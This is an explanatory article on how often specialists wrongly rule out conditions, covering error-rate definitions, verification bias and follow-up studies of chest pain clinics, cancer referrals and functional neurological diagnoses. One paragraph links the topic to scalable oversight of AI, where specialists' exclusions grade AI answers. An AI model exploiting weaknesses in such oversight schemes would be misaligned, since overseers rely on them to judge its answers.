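# How reliable are experts' negative judgments about cases outside their own specialty?

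## What counts as a negative expert judgment, and how is its reliability measured?

A negative expert judgment is an expert's statement that a case is not of a certain kind. Doctors make such judgments every day, as do fingerprint examiners who exclude a suspect and engineers who say that a fault is not in their component. Often the expert cannot say what the case is instead. For example, a family doctor may send a man with chest pain to a cardiologist, who asks about his symptoms, records an electrocardiogram, perhaps orders a scan, and writes back that the pain is not coming from his heart. She may not know the cause, which could be the gullet, the lungs or a strained muscle.

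Her statement is a "not my field" judgment, meaning a negative judgment about the expert's own field. The man's illness may well lie outside cardiology, but whether it is heart disease is a question within cardiology. Now suppose he mentions that his left arm went numb that morning, and she adds that it isn't a stroke. That is an out-of-field exclusion, a negative judgment about something in another field, here neurology. The two are easy to confuse because a doctor can say "it's not cardiac and it's not a stroke" in one sentence, but her training in cardiology supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

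A third form of negative judgment is a diagnosis that rests largely on exclusions. Idiopathic hypersomnia, for instance, is excessive sleepiness with no known cause, and a doctor may diagnose it only if no other sleep disorder, illness or drug explains the sleepiness better. *Investigation of the “Not Better Explained” Diagnosis Criteria in Sleep Disorder Classifications* (Micoulaud‐Franchi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria for ten major sleep disorders and found clauses of this sort for nine of them in the main sleep-medicine manual and for seven in the main psychiatric one. A diagnosis by exclusion sounds positive, but an error in any of the exclusions can make it wrong. If a doctor excludes five causes and has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, the diagnosis has roughly a 5% chance of being wrong.

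The reliability of negative judgments matters for AI oversight, the checking of AI systems by people. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes evaluating AI on questions too broad for any one expert by asking each specialist only whether the answer lies in their own field. If a specialist wrongly rules out the right answer, an AI system that gave that answer will lose credit for it.

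Ruling out a diagnosis can be useful even when the correct one is unknown. *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* gives the example of a patient with low mood. Once the doctor knows that an underactive thyroid is not the cause, there is no reason to prescribe thyroid hormone. The international disease classification ICD-10 has codes for suspected diseases that doctors have ruled out. According to *Coding rules for uncertain and “ruled out” diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11*, these codes apply when it is certain that the patient did not have the suspected disease, even if the actual diagnosis is unknown.

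Exclusions also differ in how much they rule out. *Role of multidetector computed tomography in the diagnosis and management of patients*, the protocol of a Scottish trial of heart scans, describes the discharge diagnosis "chest pain - myocardial infarction excluded" as unhelpful. That diagnosis rules out a heart attack but not angina (pain from narrowed heart arteries), whereas "non-cardiac chest pain" rules out both. Anyone counting errors has to decide first which of these claims is being tested.

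### Two answers to one question

We have to measure the reliability of a cardiologist's "no" by comparing her verdicts with the truth over many patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have heart disease. The cardiologist recognises 40 of them and wrongly clears the other 10. Of the 950 patients without heart disease, she rightly clears 900 and wrongly suspects 50.

| | Heart disease | No heart disease | Total |
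|---|---|---|---|
| She says "cardiac" | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| She says "not cardiac" | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the usual error rates come from dividing one number in this table by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are of the kind in question, before anyone examines them | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Miss rate | Of the cases that are of the kind, the share the expert says are not | 10 of 50 = 20% |
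| False alarm rate | Of the cases that are not of the kind, the share the expert says are | 50 of 950 = 5.3% |
| False omission rate | Of all the expert's "no" answers, the share that are wrong | 10 of 910 = 1.1% |
| Negative predictive value | Of all the expert's "no" answers, the share that are right | 900 of 910 = 98.9% |

Medical papers more often report sensitivity (80% here), which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity (94.7%), which is one minus the false alarm rate.

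The miss rate and the false omission rate describe the same ten patients but use different denominators. The miss rate is ten out of the 50 people who have heart disease, or 20%, and the false omission rate is ten out of the 910 people who were told "not cardiac", or 1.1%. A hospital manager who wants to know whether the clinic catches heart disease needs the miss rate, while a patient who has been told "not cardiac" needs the false omission rate.

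Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for either. The cardiologist is right about 940 of her 1,000 patients, or 94%. A doctor who says "not cardiac" to everybody is right about 950 of them, but his miss rate is 100%. His "no" is uninformative, because a patient who hears it still has the same 5% chance of heart disease as before. The cardiologist's "no" lowers that chance to 1.1%. The value of an impressive-looking false omission rate therefore depends on how far it falls below the base rate.

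The dependence on the base rate is easy to write out. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate,

false omission rate = *mb* / [*mb* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)].

If the cardiologist moves to a clinic where 10% of patients have heart disease and her skill stays the same, with *m* at 20% and *f* at 5.3%, her false omission rate doubles to 2.3%. At a clinic where only one patient in 200 has it, the rate falls to about 0.1%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the general rule that the rarer the disease, the surer we can be that a negative result is right.

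The false omission rate, the share of negative judgments that are wrong, can make experts look more reliable outside their specialty than they are when the condition they rule out is rare. Few patients who arrive with chest pain are having a stroke. If one in a thousand is, a cardiologist who rules out stroke in all of them will be wrong once in a thousand times, even if she knows no neurology. A low false omission rate is therefore weak evidence that an expert can judge cases in another field. To assess that ability, we would need to know how often the cardiologist misses strokes in patients who have them.

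The formula assumes that the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay constant as the base rate changes, but in practice they can change with it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a link between the base rate and a test's sensitivity or specificity. One plausible reason is that a clinic with more disease also sees a different mix of patients, some sicker and some harder to classify. A miss rate is more stable than a false omission rate, but it still depends on the group of patients in which it was measured.

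The gap between the two answers also appears in real data. Sharp, Baecker and colleagues, in *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, used the records of a Californian health system to count heart attacks that emergency departments had probably missed. They looked back 30 days from 44,473 hospital admissions for heart attack and estimated 574 probable misses, or 1.3% of heart attacks. They also looked forward from 325,088 emergency patients who went home with a diagnosis of chest pain or breathlessness, and found that 508, or 0.2% of discharges, were admitted to hospital with a heart attack within 30 days. The 1.3% roughly corresponds to the miss rate, and the 0.2% to the false omission rate.

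A two-by-two table has no cell for "I'm not sure", so when an expert is undecided, researchers have to count the case as a positive or negative judgment or drop it. *A 10-year prognostic model for patients with suspected angina*, a study of six British chest pain clinics, left out 83 patients whose diagnosis was neither angina nor non-cardiac chest pain, and another 132 with no diagnosis on file. Those numbers are small beside the 8,762 patients who remained, but undecided cases are probably harder than average, so dropping them will tend to make the doctors look more accurate than they are.

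### Finding out whether the "no" was right

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows which patients had heart disease. To establish that, researchers need a reference standard, a test or procedure whose result they treat as the truth. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* quotes three requirements for a perfect one. It must classify everybody without error, be the same for every patient, and come soon enough after the first judgment that the disease has had no time to change. Hardly any study of expert judgment meets all three. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, conclude that no method of identifying diagnostic errors is perfect and recommend combining several methods.

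The main difficulty in measuring reliability is that hardly anyone checks the cases an expert has cleared. Further testing would often be wrong, since few doctors would put a child at low risk of bowel disease through an endoscopy just to complete a data set. Even careful studies leave some cleared patients without the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up.

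Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and it can be very large. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of these have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. The scan looks normal in the other 400, of whom only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Going by the biopsies alone, the scan missed 5 cancers out of 55, a miss rate of 9%. But if the patients without biopsies have cancer at the same rates as those with them, there are 50 missed cancers among the 400 patients with normal scans and about 67 cancers among the 100 with abnormal scans. The miss rate is then 50 out of 117, or 43%.

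The correction assumes that the 40 biopsied patients were typical of the 400. That assumption is wrong if doctors chose to biopsy the ones who worried them. The result also depends on a handful of people. If the biopsies had found one cancer among the 40 instead of five, the corrected miss rate would be 13%, and with none it would be zero. A study can therefore report a very low miss rate simply because researchers checked too few of the people who were cleared.

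The easiest alternative is to follow patients and see who falls ill. In *The data of diagnostic error*, Dhaliwal and Shojania (2018) use dizziness to explain how this can be done in two directions. Researchers can start with everyone who went home with a harmless inner-ear diagnosis and count those who have a stroke within a month, or start with everyone who had a stroke and count those who had recently gone home dizzy. The method works for diseases that soon become apparent. It misses a wrong "no" that doctors correct during the same hospital stay, because the records then show only one visit.

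It can also count as a doctor's error the failure to find a disease that wasn't there yet. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, tried to account for such coincidences. They studied 302,837 hospital admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions, including heart attack and stroke, and found that in 4.5% of them an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous nine days. But older people visit emergency departments for many reasons, and 1.2% of comparable people had been sent home from one in the nine days before a randomly chosen date. Subtracting this baseline leaves 3.2% after rounding, so more than a quarter of the apparent errors were probably coincidences. The adjusted figure rises to 5.3% if the researchers look back 30 days. A longer window picks up more real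 misses but also more new disease, and billing records can't separate them.

These figures also miss some errors, because they leave out patients who die at home before returning to hospital. The missed patients are also not a representative sample of the sick. Among people with bleeding inside the skull, 31.5% of those whom an emergency department had recently sent home died, compared with 37.5% of those admitted at once. As Lin and colleagues point out, milder cases are probably easier to miss and less likely to kill, so the lower death rate does not show that missing a bleed helps the patient.

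Autopsy gives a far more definite answer, but only for patients who die and are selected for examination. If doctors request autopsies mainly when a death puzzles them, the error rate will look too high. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* cites an estimate that this bias matters little in intensive care once 30 to 40% of deaths lead to an autopsy. Autopsy rates in the studies it cites ranged from 6% to 100%, and *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* reports that autopsies are becoming rarer worldwide. Even if every death led to an autopsy, the results would describe only people sick enough to die, so they would be a poor guide to error rates in a chest pain clinic, where nearly everyone goes home well.

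In some fields, a second expert can review the same evidence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that radiologists are unusually well placed for this because the images stay in the archive and anyone can reread them years later. A cardiologist's impression of how a patient described his pain, by contrast, leaves only a few lines of notes. Even with a full record, a second reader who knows the outcome will find a faint shadow on an old scan easier to see than it was at the time. A reader who doesn't know the outcome may miss the same things as the first, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

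Researchers can check every "no" by using test cases with known answers, such as written case descriptions, actors who play patients, or stored scans with a confirmed diagnosis. These tests are less realistic than practice, because a written case gives the doctor facts that she would otherwise have had to ask for, and she knows that she is taking a test. The designers also choose the base rate, and they usually include plenty of disease, since a set of 1,000 cases with only five sick patients would be inefficient. If half the cases in a test were heart disease, the cardiologist in the invented example would have a false omission rate of about 17%, against 1.1% in her clinic, even though her skill was the same. Her miss rate would differ much less between the test and the clinic, provided the test cases were as hard as the real ones.

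## How often are specialists wrong when they say a case is not in their field?

In most studies that follow patients whom a specialist has cleared, between 0.4% and 4% of those decisions look wrong a few years later. The miss rate, the share of sick patients whom the specialist cleared, varies far more, from well under 1% in a study of neurologists to about a third in studies of chest pain clinics. Nearly all these figures come from hospital, death and cancer records rather than definitive tests, so they depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error.

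### Chest pain

Clinicians at British rapid access chest pain clinics judge thousands of cases to be outside their field. The clinics aim to see patients with new chest pain within two weeks of a family doctor's referral, and at the end of the visit the clinician records either angina or non-cardiac chest pain. Sekhri, Feder and colleagues (2007), in *How effective are rapid access chest pain clinics?*, followed 8,762 consecutive patients from six English clinics for a median of 2.6 years. Clinicians had diagnosed angina in 2,366 and non-cardiac pain in the other 6,396. The researchers counted the patients who died of coronary heart disease, had a heart attack, or went into hospital with unstable angina, in which the pain gets worse or comes on at rest.

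Within three years, 2.73% of the patients judged "non-cardiac" had one of these events, compared with 16.52% of those diagnosed with angina. The clinics were good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but the non-cardiac group was so much larger that it still included 194 of the 599 patients with events (32.4%).

If we treat every event as proof of missed heart disease, the false omission rate is 194 out of 6,396, or 3.0%, and the miss rate is 194 out of 599, or 32%. The 3.0% is slightly above the three-year figure because the researchers followed some patients for longer. Among all 8,762 patients, 6.8% had an event, so a "non-cardiac" verdict lowered the expected risk by more than half, but much of that risk remained.

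The 32% is less reliable than the 3%, because its denominator leaves out everybody with heart disease who had no event during the study. If all 2,366 angina diagnoses were right and the 194 patients were the only misses, the clinics missed just 7.6% of people with heart disease (194 of 2,560). Treatment probably raises the 32% too. According to *Are Rapid Access Chest Pain Clinics effective and fair?* (Timmis, Sekhri and colleagues, 2005), an earlier and fuller report on the same patients, 84% of those with angina left the clinic on aspirin, and about 18% later had a procedure to open or bypass narrowed arteries. Any heart attacks that this care prevented would lower the angina group's share of events and raise the other group's, even if the clinicians had missed nobody extra. On the other hand, a patient with missed angina who stayed out of hospital isn't counted as an error.

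A later cardiac event also doesn't necessarily mean that the original verdict was wrong. Some patients develop coronary disease only after the visit. Others already have narrowed arteries that cause no symptoms, while their pain comes from the gullet. A clinician who tells one of these patients that the pain is not cardiac is right about the pain, even if the patient has a heart attack the next year.

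One way to allow for this is to compare the cleared patients with the general population. Timmis and colleagues did so for deaths. They found 38 coronary deaths in the non-cardiac group, against about 41 expected from English death rates for people of the same age and sex, so the group as a whole had no excess of coronary deaths. They still thought the clinics had probably misdiagnosed most of the "non-cardiac" patients who went on to have a coronary event. They argued that patients who had been checked for heart disease should have done better than the public, yet those under 65 did slightly worse, with 24 coronary deaths against about 18 expected.

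The argument is partly convincing, but a difference of six deaths could easily be chance, and the older patients did do better than the public. Misdiagnosis surely explains some of the events, but it is hard to say whether it explains most of them, because only 155 of the 6,396 patients, about 2%, had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) during follow-up. Timmis and colleagues also point out that doctors have no internationally agreed standard for diagnosing angina, so even a thorough re-examination would have left some cases open to dispute.

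The choice of event greatly affects the false omission rate but barely changes the miss rate. Timmis and colleagues used a narrower definition that counted only coronary deaths and heart attacks, which leaves 72 events in the non-cardiac group and 203 overall. The false omission rate falls from 3.0% to 1.1%, while the miss rate rises only from 32% to 35%, because the narrower definition removes events from both groups in similar proportion.

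*A 10-year prognostic model for patients with suspected angina* reports 233 coronary deaths in the same cohort over about ten years of later follow-up. Of the patients who died, 118 had symptoms that clinicians had described as atypical or non-cardiac at the first visit. These deaths can't all be counted as missed diagnoses, because the clinicians were describing the pain, not giving a final diagnosis, and they did diagnose angina in several hundred people with atypical pain. It is also hard to infer the state of a patient's arteries at the first visit from a death years later.

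A clinic in Glasgow produced similar numbers, but its researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Taylor, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *Long-term outcome of low-risk patients attending a rapid-assessment chest pain clinic*, followed 3,378 patients for a median of six years. The clinic had classed 2,036 of them as low risk, and 3.6% of this group died of coronary disease or had a heart attack, compared with 11.9% of patients with stable coronary disease and 24.6% of those who arrived with an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina). These percentages imply that roughly 240 patients died of coronary disease or had a heart attack during follow-up, and that about 73 of them, or 31%, came from the low-risk group.

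In both studies, about a third of the events happened to people whom a clinic had cleared. Sekhri and colleagues gave more weight to the share of events that the clinics had missed, and concluded that clinics need to reduce misdiagnosis. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the clinic had reassured its low-risk patients appropriately, giving more weight to the small risk that each cleared patient faced.

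The Glasgow team's evidence was stronger in one respect, because coronary deaths in its low-risk group were only about half the local rate. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of comparison, because Glasgow has long had a high rate of coronary death, while the English researchers compared their patients with England as a whole. The Glasgow patients did no better in absolute terms. About 0.6% of them died of coronary disease or had a heart attack each year, compared with 0.4% in the English clinics.

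The results in both cohorts reflect the work of specialist clinics, including their protocols and tests, rather than the judgment of cardiologists alone. A nurse was the first contact at one of the six English clinics and shared that role with a doctor at another. A hospital doctor below consultant rank led the Glasgow clinic. A senior cardiologist might do better or worse than these clinics did.

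### When the doctor can leave the question open

The chest pain clinics almost always gave one verdict or the other, but family doctors more often record no cause, which greatly changes the error rates. *Prognosis of undiagnosed chest pain* (Jordan, Timmis and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 172,180 British adults with a first episode of chest pain, more than nine in ten of whom had it recorded in general practice. The sample excluded patients immediately diagnosed with a heart attack. At the first visit, doctors attributed the pain to something other than the heart's arteries in 39,232 patients, recorded angina in 8,260, and gave no cause for the other 124,688.

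Over the next six months, 1,284 of these people had a heart attack. Only 39 of them had been given a non-coronary diagnosis, so the false omission rate was 0.1% and the miss rate was 3%. Another 383 had been diagnosed with angina, and the other 862, two thirds of the total, had no diagnosis.

How often the doctors were wrong depends on what a missing diagnosis meant. If they recorded no diagnosis because they didn't know yet, they very rarely gave a false all-clear. If recording no diagnosis amounted to sending the patient home, the 862 count as misses too, and the miss rate becomes 70%, although the false omission rate is still only 0.5%. Only 11.7% of the undiagnosed patients had a recorded heart investigation within six months, so for many of them, having no diagnosis probably had much the same effect as a "no". But some doctors may have ordered tests that don't appear in the general practice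 records.

Jordan and colleagues focused on patients who still had no cardiovascular diagnosis after those six months. Over the next five years, 4.7% of the undiagnosed group had a cardiovascular event, compared with 3.0% of the non-coronary group. These events include strokes and heart failure as well as heart attacks. After adjustment for age, smoking and other risk factors, the undiagnosed patients' risk was about double that of the non-coronary group in the second half of the first year, and 21% higher after three years. The shrinking gap fits the idea that some of them already had heart disease when they first saw the doctor. If they had merely been less healthy in general, we might expect the gap to last.

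More recent evidence suggests that a vague diagnosis deserves some caution even after a scan. *The use of healthcare contacts following a first diagnosis of chest pain* (2025) followed Danish women for an average of about seven years. Their scans had shown no obstructive coronary artery disease. Of the women diagnosed with "non-specific chest pain", 3% had an acute coronary syndrome, compared with 2% of those with angina and 1% of a reference population. The diagnosis that sounds more reassuring therefore carried no lower a rate than angina, although the raw percentages don't show how many of these women had heart disease at the outset.

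### Cancer referrals

An all-clear from a cancer clinic is a narrower claim than "non-cardiac". In England, family doctors send patients with worrying symptoms to an urgent clinic that usually covers one organ or region of the body. *Advice after urgent suspected cancer referral when cancer is not found* reports that 93% of these patients leave without a cancer diagnosis. A lung clinic's all-clear means that its doctors found no lung cancer, and they may have had no reason to check other organs, such as the bladder.

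In *What is the risk of cancer after a negative urgent suspected cancer referral?*, Scott, Round and colleagues linked urgent referrals for suspected cancer to the national cancer registry. They looked at 1.18 million referrals from 2013–14 after which no cancer was found within a year. Over the next four years, doctors diagnosed 63,112 cancers in this group, 1.27 times as many as expected for people of the same age and sex. The main results appeared in *The Lancet Oncology* and are summarized in the ASCO Post's *Subsequent Cancer Diagnosis After No Diagnosis With Urgent Suspected Cancer Referral*.

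A ratio of 1.27 implies about 13,400 more cancers than expected. If the clinics had missed every one of these, about 1.1% of the all-clears would have been wrong. This is a rough estimate of how many misses could have surfaced after the first year. It omits earlier misses because the researchers excluded everyone diagnosed with cancer in that year, when most overlooked tumours would presumably be found.

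*Risk of cancer and repeated urgent referral after negative investigation for cancer*, a Danish registry study, covers the early period that the English study leaves out. It included 109,998 patients whose first urgent investigation had found no cancer. Within six months, 0.6% had a cancer diagnosis, 6.1% had a second referral and 2.3% had died. The 0.6% is too high as an error rate for "not my field" judgments because it includes cancers in organs that the first clinic never examined. It could also be too low if some of those who died had undiagnosed cancers.

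Scott and colleagues can separate cancers in the suspected organ from cancers elsewhere, and the difference is large. Later lung cancer was 3.0 times as common as expected after a lung referral, and later head-and-neck cancer was 3.49 times as common as expected after a head-and-neck referral. Head-and-neck cancers are rare, so the absolute excess is small. The ASCO Post gives the rate as 135 per 100,000 referrals a year, compared with about 39 expected, which is roughly one extra patient in a thousand each year.

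Many of the later cancers were not in the organ that the clinic had investigated. After a lung referral, the yearly rate per 100,000 was 1,835 for all cancers and 638 for lung cancer, so about 65% of the cancers were elsewhere. After a urological referral (for suspected cancer of the prostate, bladder, kidney or testicle), about 52% were elsewhere. A specialist who said "this is not lung cancer" was not wrong if the patient later developed bowel cancer.

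However, more than four fifths of the *excess* cancers were in the organs where the specialist had looked and found nothing. After a lung referral there were about 476 more cancers per 100,000 a year than expected, and about 425 of these were lung cancers. After a urological referral there were about 694 more than expected, and about 584 of these were urological cancers.

The cause of the excess is disputed. *Higher than expected cancer risk after ‘all clear’ at referral*, from Scott's own institute, the Wolfson Institute of Population Health, attributes it to risk factors such as smoking, alcohol and poor diet rather than to missed cancers. *Advice after urgent suspected cancer referral when cancer is not found* treats both explanations as possible. Smoking could account for much of the lung result, because patients referred with a bad cough probably include a higher proportion of smokers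 than the general population does. Extra monitoring may also contribute, especially for prostate cancer, if men keep having blood tests after an all-clear.

But the records can't rule out missed cancers either, and the timing suggests there may have been some. Scott and colleagues found the largest excess between one and two years after the referral, when the cancer rate was 1.33 times the expected rate. The average for the whole period was only slightly lower, at 1.27, so if overlooked tumours caused the early peak, there can't have been very many of them after the first year.

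Bowel cancer is the exception. People whom a clinic had cleared after a lower-gastrointestinal referral later developed it at 0.94 times the expected rate. One possible reason is that the usual investigation, colonoscopy, lets the doctor see the lining of the bowel and remove growths that might have become cancer.

Family doctors' decisions about urgent cancer referrals also have a small false omission rate but a large miss rate. *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines* examined patients who saw a GP with one of six possible signs of cancer, such as rectal bleeding or iron-deficiency anaemia. Of the 29,045 patients who did not get an urgent referral, 3.6% were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Those diagnosed made up 35% of all the patients with cancer, almost the same proportion as in the chest pain clinics. Deciding not to refer somebody urgently is a weaker judgment than saying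 they don't have cancer, and some of these patients may have had a routine referral or a test instead.

### Symptoms that no neurological disease explains

The most favourable evidence comes from neurology. Many people who see a neurologist have weakness, seizures, dizziness or headaches that no recognised disease explains, which doctors often call functional symptoms. Neurologists' judgments that these patients have no underlying disease have a poor reputation because of a long-standing fear that some of them have undetected tumours or multiple sclerosis.

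A Scottish research team tested this fear in a study of 3,781 new outpatients, and nearly every consultant neurologist in the country took part. After each appointment, the neurologist rated whether "organic" disease explained the symptoms completely, largely, somewhat or not at all. The neurologists chose "somewhat" or "not at all" for 1,144 patients. About 19 months later, the researchers asked each of these patients' family doctors whether anything had come up that would better explain the original symptoms. They also searched death records and, where necessary, went back to the neurologist.

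*The misdiagnosis of functional disorders as other neurological conditions* (Walzl, Carson and Stone, 2019) reports the result of this follow-up and the errors in the opposite direction. Four of the patients with unexplained symptoms turned out to have an unexpected disease that accounted for their symptoms, a false omission rate of 0.4%. Of the 2,378 patients with a disease diagnosis whom the researchers could follow, ten turned out to have a functional disorder instead. The neurologists had therefore recognised 2,368 patients with a neurological disease and missed four, a miss rate of about 0.2%.

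These neurologists were also better at ruling out disease than at identifying it. Of their positive diagnoses, 2.0% were wrong, five times the error rate of their negative ones. These errors included the ten patients with a functional disorder and another 38 who had a different disease from the one the neurologist had named. The negative diagnoses were also highly informative, since roughly 70% of all patients in the follow-up had a neurological disease, compared with 0.4% of those who got a negative diagnosis. The "non-cardiac" verdict in the English clinics lowered the risk of an event only from 6.8% to 3.0%.

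The two groups of researchers counted errors differently, so the gap between their results doesn't show that neurologists are that much better than chest pain clinics at ruling out disease. Sekhri and colleagues counted every later coronary event, whatever its cause. The Scottish team counted a changed diagnosis as an error only if the neurologist could have recognised the right one at the first visit and had not considered it. Among the patients with a disease diagnosis, 199 had a new condition that might have explained their symptoms better, but the researchers classed only 48 of these cases as errors. The others included cases where the disease had developed later or two doctors disagreed about the same facts. A similar review of the 194 "non-cardiac" patients with events would probably have removed some of them from the error count too.

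Nobody systematically re-examined the patients during follow-up, so a wrong verdict counted as correct if no one had reason to question it. Walzl and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated misdiagnosis for this reason, and that 19 months is too short for some conditions to emerge. The true error rate is therefore likely above 0.4%, though it would have to be many times higher to justify the old fears.

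Those fears come in large part from the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, who reported in 1965 that 33% of a group of patients with "hysteria", the older name for such symptoms, had been misdiagnosed. Some of the errors were plainly serious. His account, *Frequency of Misdiagnosis*, describes a woman of 37 with severe headaches and poor vision whose doctors diagnosed drug addiction and hysteria. She died two years later of an angioma (an abnormal growth of blood vessels) in her brain stem.

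*Systematic review of misdiagnosis of conversion symptoms and "hysteria"* (Stone, Smyth and colleagues, 2005) puts Slater's figure in context by combining 27 studies with 1,466 patients and a median follow-up of five years. The average error rate was 29% for diagnoses from the 1950s, 17% for the 1960s, and 4% for each of the next three decades. Brain scanning does not seem to be the main reason for the fall, because the rate had already dropped to 4.4% in the early 1970s, before scanners were widely available, and many of the corrected diagnoses were conditions such as epilepsy, which doctors still identify largely from history and examination.

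Stone and colleagues think that poor methods inflated the early rates. Slater, for instance, counted gallbladder disease and deaths from coronary thrombosis as misdiagnoses without describing the symptoms that had brought those patients to the doctor. Gallstones found later do not show that a neurologist was wrong about a patient's paralysed leg. Another early study contributed 29 errors to the review based on a single sentence.

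The 4% is still ten times the Scottish figure. Most of the studies in the review took place in hospital wards, where patients tend to have more severe or puzzling symptoms. The studies also lasted longer. The two studies set in neurology outpatient clinics, which resemble the Scottish clinics most closely, found no errors among 74 patients. None of the 27 studies met the reviewers' ideal of having an experienced doctor re-examine every patient and order further tests where needed, so the modern 4% could be somewhat too low.

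### The error rates compared

Each later event or changed diagnosis counts as an error in the table, except in the English cancer study, where only the cancers above the expected number count. Follow-up times and definitions of an error vary so much that small differences between rows mean little. A dash means that the miss rate cannot be calculated from the published figures.

| Study | The "no" answer | What counts as an error | False omission rate | Miss rate |
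|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sekhri and colleagues | Non-cardiac chest pain, six English clinics | Coronary death, heart attack or unstable angina, median 2.6 years | 3.0% | 32% |
| Timmis and colleagues | Same patients | Coronary death or heart attack only | 1.1% | 35% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Low risk, Glasgow clinic | Coronary death or heart attack, median 6 years | 3.6% | About 31% |
| Jordan and colleagues | Non-coronary pain, mostly family doctors | Heart attack within 6 months | 0.1% | 3% |
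| Jordan and colleagues | Non-coronary pain or no diagnosis | Heart attack within 6 months | 0.5% | 70% |
| *Risk of cancer and repeated urgent referral* | No cancer found, Denmark | Any cancer within 6 months | 0.6% | – |
| The ASCO Post, on Scott and colleagues | No cancer found within a year, England | Cancers above the expected number, years 1 to 5 | About 1.1% | – |
| *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines* | No urgent referral, family doctors | Any cancer within a year | 3.6% | 35% |
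| Walzl and colleagues | Symptoms not explained by neurological disease | Unexpected disease that explains them, about 19 months | 0.4% | About 0.2% |
| Stone and colleagues | "Hysteria" or conversion symptoms, since 1970 | Disease that explains the symptoms, median 5 years across all studies | 4% | – |

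## Do experts judge worse outside their own field, and in which direction do they err?

In most studies, experts judge worse outside their own field, although the drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of their correct answers. The direction of their errors is less certain. Specialists tend to see their own field in difficult cases, so they should be fairly reliable when they say a case falls outside it, and less reliable when they rule out someone else's field. But specialists in a busy hospital also have reasons to turn cases away. Nearly all the experiments asked experts to identify what a case was, so hardly any directly measured how well they rule things out. The best direct evidence comes from a bedside test for stroke in dizzy patients.

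### Cases from both sides of the boundary

A fair comparison gives the same experts cases from inside and outside their field. Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues (2002) did this with cardiologists and pulmonologists (lung specialists) in *The robustness of medical expertise*. Each doctor studied four written cases, two about the heart and two about the lungs, then gave a diagnosis, wrote down what they remembered and explained the patient's signs and symptoms. Both groups were faster and more accurate in their own field. Differences in case difficulty or in the groups' overall ability could not easily explain this pattern, because each set of cases was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other.

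What the doctors remembered about the cases and how they explained them did not differ significantly between the two fields. Rikers and colleagues concluded that specialists use the same kind of reasoning outside their specialty, but more slowly and less well.

The experiment bears on the theory of encapsulated knowledge. A medical student explains swollen ankles as a chain of steps in which the right side of the heart pumps weakly, blood backs up in the veins, and fluid leaks into the tissue. After seeing enough patients, a doctor condenses that chain into the concept "right heart failure" and goes straight from the ankles to the label, though she can still spell out the steps. *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1992) describes three stages in which doctors learn the biology, gain practical experience, and then merge the two. Rikers, Loyens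 and Schmidt (2004) found that family doctors did better than students on every kind of test item, and did best on items that used encapsulated concepts.

If doctors learn to pack step-by-step biology into concepts by seeing many patients of one kind, a specialist outside her field should have to go back to the individual steps. An experiment with cardiologists and neurologists tested this prediction and supported it. The doctors studied two cases for three minutes each. The cardiologists diagnosed the cases more accurately than the neurologists and used more packed concepts when recalling and explaining them.

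Two other experiments suggest that experts reason in much the same way outside their field. In *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (2000), Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen gave heart and lung cases to neurologists and medical students. The neurologists were faster and more accurate than the students and relied more on concepts that condense detailed knowledge, as doctors working inside their field had done in earlier studies. No heart or lung specialists took part, however, so the comparison with them is indirect. In *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts* (2003), cardiologists, pulmonologists and advanced students received heart cases in stages, from the patient's history to the laboratory results. The groups differed mainly in speed and accuracy, and concentrated on much the same parts of the case.

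These results may conflict less than they seem. Heart and lung specialists both see many breathless patients, so a pulmonologist may have packed concepts for heart disease that a neurologist lacks. The experiments also used only two to four cases each, so they could easily have missed a real difference in reasoning.

The dispute matters for negative judgments because a change in reasoning could warn experts that they are outside their specialty. A cardiologist who has to work through the biology of a lung case may realise that she is outside hers. If the case feels much like any other, she has one less reason to hold back from a negative judgment, though how well experts' confidence tracks their errors is a separate question.

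### How large the drop is

Chess gives the clearest estimate, because rating systems put every player's general skill on one scale. Bilalić and colleagues, in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), tested expert players who were about equally strong but specialised in different openings. The players remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. On a bell curve, that is roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its top sixth.

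In their own openings, the chess players followed a few lines of play deeply. In other openings, they considered more options but looked less far ahead. Bilalić and colleagues concluded that familiarity with a problem area matters more than general problem-solving strategy. This suggests that even a very able expert may struggle to reason through cases in a neighbouring field, although chess positions may reward memory for specific patterns more than medical cases do.

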